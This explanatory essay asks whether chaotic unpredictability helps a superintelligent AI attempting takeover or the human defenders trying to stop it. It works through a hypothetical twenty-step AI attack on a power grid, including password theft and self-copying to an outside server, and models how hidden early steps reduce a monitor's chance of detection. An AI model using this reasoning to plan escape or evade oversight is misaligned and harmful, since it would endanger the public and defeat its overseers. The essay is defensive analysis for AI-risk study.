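# Whether chaotic unpredictability favors an AI attacker or human defenders

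## Chaos, plans and disruption

Many arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence concern a hypothetical contest in which a superintelligent AI, a system far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, tries to take control of the world and people try to stop it. Those who expect the AI to win tend to cite its skill in planning. One reply draws on chaos theory, the branch of mathematics that studies systems that follow fixed rules but resist long-range forecasting. It holds that long plans in such systems tend to fail however clever the planner, so the side that depends on a long plan should suffer more. On this view, that side is the AI, because a takeover needs a whole sequence of events to succeed, while its human opponents need only disrupt one of them. But the same unpredictability may instead help an attacker that acts fast, tries often and picks its moment.

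If disorder reliably favors the defender (the side that wants to keep what it has, possibly with AI tools of its own), an AI would need an enormous lead in ability before an attack was worth the risk, and humanity has a protection it didn't have to build. If disorder favors the attacker (the side that starts the conflict to change who holds power or what survives), or favors neither side, that protection doesn't exist and humanity needs other safeguards.

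### A game of pinball

The defining feature of chaos is sensitive dependence, which means that tiny differences in a system's starting state grow into large differences later. This can happen without any chance involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as behavior that looks random but obeys precise rules.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, worked the idea through for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. His machine is a physicist's simplification. Three round disks stand at the corners of a triangle on a level, frictionless board, the ball never slows down, and the player wants it to go on bouncing between the disks for as long as possible. Suppose the player launches the ball twice, in exactly the same direction but from two points a hair's breadth apart. Because a disk is curved, the two balls strike it at slightly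 different angles, and each bounce doubles the difference in angle. The paths then spread as the balls cross to the next disk. If each disk has radius R and the gap between disks is L, the distance between the two paths grows at every bounce by a factor of at least 2L/R. Heninger took R as 2 cm and L as 5 cm, which makes the factor 5, so that after n bounces

errorₙ ≥ 5ⁿ × error₀.

An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ meters, grows roughly 244 million times over twelve bounces, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the disk's center may miss it.

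Two measures describe how bad this is. The error-doubling time is how long an error in the forecast takes to double, which on Heninger's table is a little under half a bounce. The prediction horizon is the time after which a forecast is no better than knowing the system's long-run averages. The two are connected:

prediction horizon ≈ doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error).

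The number of bounces a player can foresee grows only with the logarithm of the player's precision. Placing the ball to within a tenth of a millimeter lets the player foresee about three bounces, and atomic precision, which is a million times finer, raises that to only twelve. For an object as heavy as a steel ball, the quantum limit on precision is far smaller than the atom's width that Heninger derives from quantum mechanics, but ten million times more precision would add only ten more bounces. Weather forecasts are limited in the same way, over a longer timescale. Heninger and Johnson (2023) write in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that simulations of the atmosphere beat historical averages for about ten days and then do worse than the averages.

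Some people are still very good at pinball. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper, send it up a ramp whose path they know, and catch it again, which keeps it out of the part of the board where it would bounce around. He took this as support for his view, because the experts have to avoid the chaos. A commenter on the forum copy of *You can't predict a game of pinball* took it as a refutation, quoting the writer Gwern's remark that professionals can keep a ball in play for days. The critics have the stronger argument about skill. Heninger proved a limit on forecasting a ball that nobody touches, but he did not prove a limit on the score, which corresponds to what a would-be conqueror cares about.

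### Other kinds of unpredictability

In ordinary speech, "chaos" means anything that upsets a plan, and much of the debate about AI uses the word that way. This usage covers at least four different things. Chaos in the strict sense is the growth of small errors in a system that follows fixed rules. Noise is random disturbance, such as a faulty fuse or a dropped radio signal, and it can ruin a plan without growing. Hidden information is a fact that one side has and the other lacks. The fourth is the opponent's deliberate choices, which may change because the opponent has guessed the plan.

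A supply convoy might arrive a day late because a storm delayed it, a radio failed, and its commander did not know that the enemy, expecting a convoy, had destroyed a bridge. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general and theorist, used the word "friction" for all the accidents, delays and errors that separate a war from its plan. Judging which side gains from them requires separating their causes, because the remedies differ. Even much better measurement of a chaotic system extends forecasts only a little, while better measurement of a hidden fact can quickly remove the uncertainty, as when a spy photographs the enemy's map. Spare parts and wide safety margins can handle much of the noise. Against a thinking opponent, even an accurate forecast can become wrong once someone acts on it. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) makes this point about financial markets, which it calls "anti-inductive"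 because a pattern in prices disappears once somebody finds it and trades on it.

Only strict chaos sets a prediction horizon that no intelligence can extend very far, and few real conflicts have been shown to be chaotic. In the same survey, AI Impacts looked for chaos in human affairs at every level from molecules to society. Its clearest example at the level of society was traffic flow. It found some evidence from financial markets but was skeptical of it, left the question of whether one person can change the course of events to historians, and gave no example from war. Chaos is hard to distinguish from noise even with good instruments. Researchers disagree about whether the electrical activity of a normal brain is chaotic or merely noisy, although it is clearly chaotic during an epileptic seizure.

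Wars are unpredictable in large part because information is hidden, and an AI that could read its opponents' messages would gain much of that information while its opponents would not. The unpredictability of war is therefore not enough to show that the mathematics of pinball applies to it.

### Chaos that two opponents make between them

Conflict may be more chaotic than the weather in one respect, because two sides that keep adapting to each other can produce chaos without any outside influence. Galla and Farmer (2011) showed this with simulations in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2013.

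Their two players, Alice and Bob, each have 50 possible moves. A random draw fixes what each player earns from every pair of moves. Both then learn by a rule that experimental economists use as a rough model of how people learn in games. Alice keeps a score Qᵢ for each move i and updates it at every step:

Qᵢ(t+1) = (1 − α) Qᵢ(t) + Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ yⱼ(t).

Here Πᵢⱼ is what she earns when she plays i against Bob's j, and yⱼ is how often Bob plays j. The number α sets how quickly she forgets, from 0 for a perfect memory to 1 for none. She plays each move i with probability proportional to exp(βQᵢ), so a large β makes her strongly favor moves that have worked. Bob follows the same rule, which contains no randomness once the payoffs are fixed.

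In some games both players settle on a fixed strategy. In others their strategies repeat in a cycle, and over a large range of settings they vary chaotically and indefinitely, with quiet spells and sudden bursts. The outcome depends mainly on how long the players remember (relative to β) and how directly their interests clash. Play tends to settle when memories are short and one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, and tends not to when memories are long and the payoffs are unrelated. The most complex motion appeared when memories were long and the payoffs were opposed, but not completely. Galla and Farmer say they do not know why.

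A long struggle between an AI and human institutions roughly resembles a moderately opposed game between players who forget little. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) extended the simulations and found that complex behavior becomes more likely as the number of players rises. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, raising everyone's learning rate was enough to make a stable system unstable or chaotic, so quick adaptation can itself cause disorder.

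If play falls into a cycle or a simple form of chaos, a careful observer can predict the opponent by collecting data and finding earlier moments that resemble the present one. If play depends on too many independent variables, no reasonable amount of data is enough for this. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are unlearnable in this sense for any method that works from past behavior. An AI would lose part of its advantage in those games.

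However, players in the model adjust slowly compared with the speed of play, so each sees many rounds before changing much. A surprise attack that succeeds in its first week would not give anyone enough rounds to learn from. This kind of chaos arises in long contests, and people disagree about whether a conflict with an AI would be long.

### From a cap on prediction to a match for AI

The boldest version of the argument is that unpredictability removes the danger altogether. The Conversation's *Will AI take over?* argues that a growing intelligence must reach a point where its predictions stop improving, so the laws of physics rule out a runaway AI. Heninger and Johnson, who have done the most to bring chaos theory into the subject, claim much less.

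AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) disputes the assumption that enough intelligence can do practically anything. Some tasks limit how well anyone can perform, and in a provably chaotic system this limit can be proved. The paper compares three games. Nearly everyone plays tic-tac-toe perfectly. In chess, people fall well short of what machines can do. In pinball, neither humans nor machines can plan beyond a few bounces. The paper also dismisses a kind of story that circulates among people who worry about AI, in which a confined machine says one odd sentence to its keeper and sets off a chain of events, too subtle for humans to follow, that ends in factories for building deadly machines. It argues that such a plan will fail because the chain will involve a chaotic system at some point.

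The page itself acknowledges that few people's fears rest on that story, and Heninger and Johnson also qualify the rest. Averages are often predictable even when details are not. For example, a forecaster can know a place's climate without knowing next month's weather. In some chaotic systems, though, the averages also drift unpredictably. Engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or make it irrelevant. It is also hard to show that chaos is present in messy systems with many variables.

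Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. A footnote explains that they don't use "chaotic" in its full formal sense, though sensitivity to starting conditions is crucial. They argue that humans facing a superintelligent AI would have their own AI systems for "short-term" work, meaning work that people can judge on its merits when it is done, such as a piece of software or a design for a bridge. The relevant contest is therefore between an AI with long-term goals and humans with short-term AI tools. The AI's special advantage would have to lie in long-term strategy, where they think additional intelligence helps least. As the horizon lengthens, the error of even the best forecast rises until it matches that of a simple rule of thumb, and beyond that point more intelligence no longer gives a better forecast.

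Barak and Edelman cite as evidence test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations, grouped by later occupation. Doctors averaged 7.4 and economists 7, compared with 6.2 for mayors, 6.4 for members of parliament and 6.7 for heads of companies with at least 250 employees. They reason that if raw cognitive ability were the key to long-range leadership, leaders would come from the very top of the scale.

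This support is weak because the scores compare people with other people, over a range much smaller than the gap at issue. AI Impacts adds that the same pattern would appear if leaders needed both charm and intelligence and few candidates had plenty of both. It also corrects the theory. Finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system, and knowing when to use them, is hard, so the skill needed for the best possible performance does not necessarily fall as the horizon lengthens, though each further increase in intelligence helps less. Heninger and Johnson doubt that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable and because intelligence is useful even in chaotic systems. They think Barak and Edelman have shown that the gap may be smaller than it looks, but not that it is close to zero.

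Part of Barak and Edelman's 2022 essay is also out of date. They observed that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, had achieved little outside games, and argued that the training signal may fade exponentially as the reward moves further off. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a standard part of training AI agents for long tasks. The argument from chaos does not depend on that observation, but it has a more serious weakness. Barak and Edelman include hacking among the fields in which AI will surpass people, yet they picture a takeover as a long process of founding companies, winning elections in several countries and building laboratories in secret. If an attack could instead consist mostly of hacking and be over in days, it would fall within the period in which they say AI has the advantage. They do hope that people with AI tools could make important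 systems far harder to break into, in which case the outcome would depend on computer security, and chaos would play a small part.

The most general objection to arguments of this kind is that they prove too much. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a LessWrong post, gives a simple version of such an argument: achieving goals takes planning, planning takes prediction, and chaotic systems are common and resist prediction, so superintelligence is impossible. The same reasoning would rule out humans, yet humans exist and have reached the moon. A defender of the argument can answer that people have already found most of the world's regularities, leaving little but chaos for anything smarter. The post replies that nobody has shown this, that it fits poorly with the scientific progress most people still expect, and that it would require ruling out every way of avoiding or controlling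 a chaotic system. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* illustrated how much room for improvement might remain by describing an AI that could do the work of ten trillion bright and conscientious people, each thinking at a hundred times human speed, but still could not predict next month's weather.

That refutes the claim that chaos makes a dangerous AI impossible, but it is a much weaker objection to the claim that chaos favors human defenders. People plan successfully in a chaotic world, but they rarely do so against an opponent who is working to make the plan fail.

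### The attacker's plan and the defender's disruption

A limit on foresight that applies to both sides does more harm to the side that needs to see further. This suggests a claim that the historical and technical cases can test, which is that the attacker needs a plan to work, while the defender needs only disruption. Disruption means making an opponent's plan fail without having to bring about any particular outcome in its place, and it takes little foresight. A defender who cuts the power to a data center that the attacker's plan depends on does not need to know what the world will look like in a month. Sensitive dependence also helps the defender, since a small disturbance can push a delicate plan far off course.

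Which side disruption favors then depends on which side has the longer plan. If an attacker only wants to wreck something, the defender has the longer one, because it must keep a long chain of things working, such as electricity, food and a command that people obey. An attacker's plan to win power could also fail and still kill a great many people. Where the attacker does have the longer plan, each added step lowers its chance of success, at a rate that can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

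A long plan can be revised as events unfold. How quickly a side can do this depends on its correction interval, the time it needs to see what has happened, decide and act again. According to AI Impacts, controlling a chaotic system requires inputs of the same kind as the disturbances, and they must arrive before the errors have had time to grow. A side that can manage this doesn't need a long forecast. The critic of the pinball essay gives the example of a fusion reactor, where the hot gas is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if fast, fairly simple control systems did not keep pushing it back. He concludes that speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another. An AI that thinks much faster than people would seem to benefit from this, at least where it can act through computers and need not wait for physical deliveries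 or human approval. But defenders can also use fast correction. In the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter argues that opponents with tighter feedback loops can cancel the influence of a much more intelligent actor unless that actor can reliably disable them. The commenter adds that they can make themselves harder to manipulate by basing some decisions on random numbers the actor cannot influence.

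Whether disorder helps or hurts an AI attacker can depend on how many attempts it gets. Disorder makes the results of an attack vary more, which hurts an attacker with a good plan and only one attempt. An attacker that can fail a hundred times with little harm to itself may benefit, because it needs only one lucky run. Repetition can also work against the attacker if the defender learns from each failure. In the worst case for the attacker, the first failure leads people to find the AI and switch it off.

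Finally, surprise means acting at a time, in a place or in a way that the other side has not prepared for. Defenders can easily disrupt a plan only if they know it exists. An attacker who stays hidden until the last few steps faces opposition only during those steps. Accidents may still upset the earlier steps, but no enemy is there to make the accidents worse. However, secrecy tends to lengthen a plan. Laboratories like the ones Barak and Edelman imagine take years to build in secret, and at any point in those years a chance inspection, a talkative supplier or an unexplained electricity bill could reveal them.

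## A twenty-step attack worked in numbers

Suppose an AI running in a company's data center tries to seize a regional power grid. It has to complete twenty steps, which include stealing a password, copying itself to a server outside the company, raising money and breaking into the grid operator's network. The percentages in this example are made up, so we can't use them to estimate a real attack's chance of success, but we can use them to compare how disruption, repair, repeated attempts and speed each affect the same plan.

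### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, that the attack fails if any step fails, and that the result of one step has no influence on the others. Then n steps all succeed with probability

P = pⁿ.

If an attack has n = 20 steps and each succeeds with probability p = 95%, the whole attack succeeds with probability P of about 36%, so the attacker fails nearly two times in three.

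Ord (2025) applied the same arithmetic to real AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. He used tests by METR, a research organization that had run agents on 170 tasks and compared their success with the time a human needs for each task. He found that a model with a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. In this model, an agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The invented attacker has a half-life of between thirteen and fourteen steps and would succeed 13% of the time with a forty-step plan.

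Defenders can make the attack unlikely to succeed without blocking any step completely. If changing passwords more often and checking unusual payments lowers each step's chance of success from 95% to 90%, the whole attack's chance of success falls by two thirds, to 12%. This simple argument for the defender assumes that one failed step ends the attack.

### Repair

Now let the attacker retry each failed step once. A step fails only if both tries fail, so the formula becomes

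P = [1 − (1 − p)²]ⁿ.

The attack now succeeds 95% of the time without disruption and 82% of the time with it. A disrupted attacker that can repair its mistakes succeeds more than twice as often as an undisrupted attacker that can't. To bring the repairing attacker down to 36%, defenders would have to raise the failure rate of each step from 5% to about 22%.

But a second try helps only if the step can still succeed after the first failure. The attacker can correct a mistyped command in a few seconds. A forged payment that a bank clerk reports to the police may end the whole plan, and a password that the operator no longer accepts will fail again. If only half of the failed steps allow a useful second try, the undisrupted attack succeeds 59% of the time.

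Ord took his model's good fit as indirect evidence that agents at the time recovered poorly from earlier mistakes. The humans in METR's data did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, which may mean that they were better at recovering, though Ord notes that a mixture of stronger and weaker people would produce the same curve. METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), compared failed runs by an early GPT-4 model and a newer model. The older model tended to repeat the action that had failed, while the newer one was much more able to adapt. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information. An attacker can't correct a failed step without knowing that it failed, so a defender may gain more from a decoy server that appears to carry out the attacker's commands than from a control that visibly blocks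 them.

### Ten attempts

An attempt is one run of the attack from start to success or failure. If the attacker can make m attempts, each with chance P, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − P)ᵐ.

With a 36% chance of success per attempt, an attacker has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If disruption lowers the chance per attempt to 12%, the chance over ten attempts is still 73%, so a defender who only makes each attempt harder will probably lose in the end.

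Defenders who learn from each failed attack do much better. If every failed attempt halves the next one's chance of success, the chances run 36%, 18%, 9% and so on, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 56%. Attempts after the first few add little, and even an unlimited number would not raise the total above 57%.

| | 95% a step | 90% a step |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no retries | 36% | 12% |
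| One attempt, each failed step retried once | 95% | 82% |
| Ten independent attempts, no retries | 99% | 73% |
| Ten attempts, each failure halving the next chance | 56% | 22% |

Halving is a generous assumption for the defender. If each failure cuts the next chance by only a tenth, ten attempts starting at 36% still give a 93% chance of at least one success. The attacker may also learn. Yin, Wang, Evans and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, followed repeated attempts by scientists to win grants, by founders to sell or float their companies, and by terrorist organizations to cause casualties. The terrorism data came from a database of 170,350 attacks by 3,178 organizations between 1970 and 2017. In their model, a threshold separates those who stagnate after failing from those who improve, and near it two organizations with similar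 abilities and ways of learning can have very different outcomes. They report broad support for the model in all three fields. An attacker on the improving side of such a threshold would see its chances rise with each attempt unless the defenders learned faster.

All of this assumes that the attacker can try again after a failed attempt. If the first failure gets the AI switched off, it has only one attempt, and its chance of success is 36% again. People disagree about how many attempts an AI would really get.

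### The defender's chance of noticing

The multiplication that hurts a long plan also helps anyone watching for it. If defenders have probability d of detecting the attack at each step, they detect it somewhere in n steps with probability

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

A monitor that catches only 5% of steps (d = 5%) has a 64% chance of catching at least one step of a twenty-step plan (n = 20) before the plan is complete.

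Detection also limits what repair can do, because a retry can fix a failed step but can't undo a detection. Suppose that each attempt at a step carries a 5% risk of detection, and that any detection ends the attack. An attacker without retries then completes all twenty steps 13% of the time. Allowing one retry for each failed step raises this to only about a third, far below the 95% that the same attacker would manage if nobody were watching.

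Surprise lowers the chance of detection by reducing the number of steps that anyone can see. If the first fifteen steps leave no visible trace and the 5% risk per step applies only to the last five, the chance of detection drops from 64% to 23%. Detection is also useful only if the defenders can act on it. If they detect the attack at step nineteen, they have one step left in which to find out what is happening, agree on a response and carry it out.

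### When failures share a cause

The formulas multiply probabilities, which is correct only if the results are independent. In a real attack, a single cause can affect many steps. For example, the grid operator's security may be lax or tight throughout, and the attacker may not know which.

Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and each step succeeds 99% of the time against lax security and 91% against tight security, so the average is still 95%. The chance that all twenty steps succeed rises from 36% to 48%, because the attack gets through 82% of the time where security is lax. But the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds falls from 99% to 90%, because where security is tight, each new attempt meets the obstacles that stopped the last. In the extreme case, where half of all possible targets have a hidden defense that defeats the plan every time, no number of attempts can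 raise the chance above 50%. Shared causes therefore make a single long attack more likely to succeed than the simple formula suggests, but they also make repeating it less useful.

Real AI agents show this pattern. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, which found that when an agent ran the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again. Zhao adds that runs launched together can agree for reasons unrelated to the task, such as shared infrastructure or settings that make the model give nearly the same answer every time. If an attacking AI sends out ten copies of itself, their combined chance of success may therefore be closer to that of one attempt than to that of ten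 independent attempts.

We also don't know whether a real AI attacker's chance of failure would rise, fall or stay the same from step one to step twenty. Ord changed his mind about this in 2026 and concluded that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the curves behind that conclusion can't support it. If each task had a constant failure rate but some tasks were harder than others, the successes on long tasks would come mostly from the easier ones, and the combined curve would look just like one with a falling failure rate. A rising rate could also produce the same curve. Comparing repeated runs of the same task gives some evidence about which is right. In an older set of METR's data, Zhao finds that the failure rate is more likely to be rising than falling for five leading models. That result rests on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and in the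 newer data it depends on how METR obtained the human times.

Defenders have the same problem with their monitoring. If there is a 50% chance that the monitor cannot detect the attacker's method at all, and it otherwise catches each step 10% of the time, the average detection rate is still 5% per step, but the chance of detection over twenty steps falls from 64% to 44%. Defenders would gain more from two monitors that work in different ways than from one that is slightly more sensitive.

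### How often a side must correct its course

So far a step has either worked or failed. In a chaotic system things also go wrong gradually, as a small error in the plan's picture of the world keeps growing. If the starting error is e and the error doubles in time T, then after a time t it has reached

e × 2^(t/T).

The plan goes off course when this exceeds E, the largest error it can tolerate. Solving for t gives the longest correction interval a side can afford:

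correction interval ≤ T × log₂(E/e).

This uses the prediction horizon formula for a different purpose. A side that acts again before its forecast becomes useless can take a new measurement, which brings the error back down to e and starts a new prediction horizon.

If E/e = 16, an error can double four times before it does harm. A side that corrects its course once a day can then cope with an error-doubling time as short as 6 hours, but a side that corrects once a week needs at least 42 hours. An AI that could correct every hour would manage with a doubling time of 15 minutes.

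Suppose errors double every 6 hours. The side that corrects weekly then goes through 28 doublings between corrections, while the side that corrects daily goes through four. To make up for the 24 extra doublings with better measurement, the weekly side would have to measure about 17 million times more precisely. Correcting seven times as often would achieve the same. Speed therefore helps more than foresight in such a system. A given improvement in measurement adds only a fixed amount of time before errors grow too large, while a short correction interval lets a side continue for as long as it can keep measuring and acting. Even in a slow system, where errors take three days to double, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about 30 days.

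Whether "only" is the right word depends on how long the contest lasts. An attack that takes a week needs no correction if its planner can predict 30 days ahead, and an attacker with a large lead in measurement might choose to attack in such a window. The formula also assumes that the side can act on what it sees. AI Impacts gives the weather as an example of a chaotic system that people can partly control, by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust what they do every day. The human brain is much harder to control. Where brain activity is chaotic, errors typically grow large in less than a second, and AI Impacts concludes that complete control of a brain would take corrections more than once a second, some of them at a microscopic scale inside the skull. An AI trying to steer a politician by email has to wait hours between corrections.

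### Steering chaos with small nudges

Because of sensitive dependence, a tiny disturbance can ruin a plan, but a tiny push in the right place can also have a large effect. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) introduced a method based on such pushes.

A chaotic system never settles down, but its motion contains infinitely many regular cycles. All of them are unstable, so the system comes near one, follows it briefly and drifts away. The controller first records the system for a while, finds some of these cycles in the data and chooses the one that best suits its goal. It also measures how that cycle shifts when it slightly changes a setting, such as a voltage. It then waits until the system happens to pass close to the chosen cycle, adjusts the setting just enough to push the system back toward it, and repeats this on every round.

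A simplified version shows why the waiting is necessary. Let xₙ be the system's distance from the chosen cycle on round n, let that distance grow by a factor λ each round, and let uₙ be the nudge:

xₙ₊₁ = λxₙ + uₙ.

To make the next distance zero, the controller sets uₙ = −λxₙ. If its strongest possible nudge is U, this works only when xₙ is no larger than U/λ. Further away, the controller has to wait for the system to wander back. Ott and colleagues tested their full method on a standard two-variable example of chaos, starting from 128 random points, and found that the average wait rose roughly as their theory predicted when they weakened the nudges. According to a Caltech text on the method, a controller with good knowledge of the system can shorten the wait by steering it toward the desired region, which is one place where greater intelligence would help.

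The method needs no equations for the system, but the attacker must be able to observe the system's state and adjust the dial on every round. Ott and colleagues remark that chaos can be "a great advantage" to a controller, who can use small nudges to pick any of many different cycles and switch between them later. In a system with one stable cycle, small nudges would change very little. A fast AI with constant access to a chaotic system might therefore prefer it to an orderly one.

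No one has controlled a society in this way. ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022) reports that two Japanese scientists used tiny disturbances to keep a toy model of the weather in one of its two regimes. This was a greatly simplified version of something the mathematician John von Neumann had hoped for in 1950. Some systems are easier to control and need no observation. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of the double pendulum, one rod hanging from another, which a rapid vibration can hold upright.

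A slow controller can partly make up for its slowness by calculating its corrections in advance. In *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) studied systems that move as fast as the controller can respond, or faster. They calculated each nudge one or more rounds before it was due, which left time to measure and act. However, any measurement error grows during the rounds in between, so the method helps a controller that is slightly too slow but does little for one that is a hundred times too slow.

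### When the opponent nudges too

Ott and colleagues also added random noise. If the noise stayed below a certain size, the system remained on its cycle. Occasional larger noise sometimes knocked the system off, and the controller had to wait for another chance to bring it back. An opponent is worse than random noise because it can push in the most harmful direction every time.

In the simplified version, suppose the opponent can also push the system, with strength up to V. If the controller sees the push before choosing its nudge, it can hold the system in place as long as U ≥ V. If both act at the same moment, the controller can't respond until the next round, when the push has grown to λV, so it needs U ≥ λV. If errors double each round, a controller that can't see the opponent's push before acting must be at least twice as strong as the opponent.

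Alfaro, Capeáns and Sanjuán (2025), in *Two-Player Yorke's Game of Survival in Chaotic Transients*, studied a contest of this kind. Two players nudge the same chaotic system. The holder has to keep it inside a certain region forever, while the expeller wins by getting it out once. This is close to the contrast between a plan and its disruption. The system's own dynamics favor the expeller, since without any nudges it would almost always leave the region eventually. The holder can still win if its nudges are strong enough. When its nudges were limited to 0.038, more than double the expeller's 0.016, and it had the advantage of moving second, the holder could guarantee victory from some starting points, and the expeller could guarantee it from all the others.

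For a large share of the strengths that Alfaro and colleagues tried, a player who could see the other player's move could guarantee victory from exactly the same starting points as one who couldn't, though it could usually win with smaller nudges. This slightly weakens the idea that an AI able to read its opponents' messages must win, at least where strength and position already decide the outcome.

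An AI that wants to seize the grid and keep it is the holder in this game. An AI that only wants to bring the grid down is the expeller, and the defenders have the harder job. But they may not need to be the stronger side. *Avoiding extremes using Partial Control* (Das and Yorke, 2015) shows how the weaker side can succeed in a toy model of an economy, where growth rises slowly, overheats and crashes. Outside disturbances can shift growth by up to 0.05 a year, and the government can respond by up to 0.04 after seeing each disturbance. The government is too weak to make the economy follow a particular path. It can still prevent a crash forever, even if an enemy chooses the disturbances, provided that growth starts in one of three narrow safe ranges and the government steers it back into one of them every year. If the government's strength falls below about 0.036, the safe ranges vanish and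 an enemy can always force a crash.

This is more favorable to defenders than the game of holder and expeller alone. People defending a power grid can accept many different states, and a looser goal takes less strength to protect. An attacker who needs one particular outcome, such as a working grid under its control, can't loosen its goal in the same way. However, both models assume each player knows exactly how the system moves when nobody intervenes, and Das and Yorke's government must also respond to every disturbance before the next one arrives. A government that took a month to respond to weekly disturbances would lose the guarantee, however wide its safe ranges were.

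## The surprise invasions of France in 1940 and Ukraine in 2022

In May 1940 Germany invaded France and the Low Countries, and six weeks later France signed an armistice. In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, planning to win in ten days, but within six weeks its troops had left the whole region around Kyiv, the capital. Both attackers achieved surprise because the defenders had placed many of their best forces elsewhere, and both then ran into traffic jams, broken communications and outdated orders. The German attack succeeded despite this disorder, so disorder does not always favor the defender.

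### Friction and the argument over planning

*Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (Watts, 1996) dates Clausewitz's first known use of "friction" to a letter of September 1806, less than three weeks before Napoleon destroyed the Prussian army in which Clausewitz was serving. That army had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff, and Clausewitz complained that constant friction with other people's opinions was paralyzing his mentor, Gerhard von Scharnhorst. He did not yet apply the word to the enemy or to luck. In an 1811 lecture at the Berlin war college, he named two sources of friction: chance events, which affect everything, and the many difficulties that keep an army from carrying out a precise plan accurately.

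Beyerchen (1992), in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, connects these ideas with modern mathematics. In a linear system, effects are proportional to causes, and the whole equals the sum of its parts, so a planner can solve each part separately and add up the answers. Beyerchen argues that Clausewitz saw war as breaking both rules. A small quarrel can set off an enormous war if two peoples are already hostile. Each side's moves also depend on the other's, as in wrestling, where opponents twist each other into positions that neither could hold alone. Clausewitz compared the theory of war to an object hanging between three magnets, which stood for popular passion, chance and government policy. Beyerchen links this image to a pendulum swinging above magnets, a common demonstration of sensitive dependence. He concludes that people can predict very little about the course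 of any particular war.

Other readers of Clausewitz think this emphasis neglects how much he wrote about planning. On their reading, planning can still work because a good planner predicts the enemy's responses and allows for them. Friction makes this extremely hard, which is why Clausewitz valued the commander's genius so highly.

The two readings disagree more about what Clausewitz meant than about how war works. A general can prepare for three possible enemy moves without knowing which one will come. Beyerchen's argument also relies on interpreting a book, which cannot establish how fast errors grow in a real campaign. Nonlinear systems are not always chaotic, and Beyerchen notes that chaos and predictable order can exist in the same system.

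Watts has a more useful idea for comparing two sides in a war. He doubts that technology will ever remove friction, but he thinks the total matters less than how much each side has relative to the other. An army can win despite a great deal of friction if its enemy has more. He also proposed measuring friction by the time a side takes to complete a decision cycle, which is close to the correction interval. A headquarters that can't find its own units or get a message through will take longer to respond. In the preface to a later edition, Watts (2004) adds a working hypothesis that having less friction than the enemy widens a side's own choices, narrows the enemy's, or does both.

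Decision time is an imperfect measure, since a side can be slow because its leaders are cautious, and a fast decision can be wrong. But we can compare it across the two invasions. Watts judges that the winning side in the Gulf War of 1991 met about as much friction as the Germans did when they conquered France in 1940, and he does not think either amount was small.

### Through the Ardennes to the Channel

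French and British commanders expected the main German attack to come through central Belgium, and when the invasion began on 10 May they sent their best mobile forces there. Germany did attack in Belgium and the Netherlands, but it sent seven of its ten armored divisions further south through the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills and narrow roads in Luxembourg and southeastern Belgium. The French command did not believe a large armored force could cross the Ardennes and fight its way over the River Meuse within a few days, so it left weaker divisions to guard the river around the town of Sedan.

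An accident may have helped Germany arrive at this plan. In January a German aircraft made a forced landing in Belgium, carrying an officer with papers about an earlier plan. That plan put the main attack further north. Hitler already had doubts about it, and historians disagree about how much the accident affected him, but in February he adopted the new plan. The captured papers also encouraged the Allies to keep expecting an attack through central Belgium. The accident spoiled the earlier plan but did Germany no harm, because Germany still had months to write another.

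The German march through the Ardennes was disorderly. Tens of thousands of vehicles shared a few roads, and units blocked one another in jams that stretched back for many miles. A heavy air attack on the columns could have wrecked the German timetable. Allied pilots reported the columns, but the French command kept treating central Belgium as the main front and did not order such an attack. The attacker depended on a long, fragile series of steps that the defender had the means to disrupt, but the defender did not understand what was happening until too late.

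The first German units reached the Meuse at Sedan on 12 May and attacked across it the next day. French officers had expected them to wait several days for heavy artillery, but the Germans used bombers instead. Several of the crossings failed. In one sector where most of the boats failed to cross, Sergeant Walter Rubarth got over with a handful of men and knocked out a line of bunkers without waiting for instructions. German forces also attacked across the river at Monthermé and Dinant, further north. The plan required crossing the Meuse, but it did not depend on any single boat, unit or town.

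That evening a false rumor that German tanks had crossed the river spread among the French artillery behind Sedan, and much of the 55th Infantry Division fled. French commanders decided to counterattack with tanks and infantry, but the attack did not start until the next morning. By then German tanks had crossed on a new bridge and were there to meet it. A stronger French armored force reached the area later that day, but its commander postponed his attack and spread his tanks along a defensive line.

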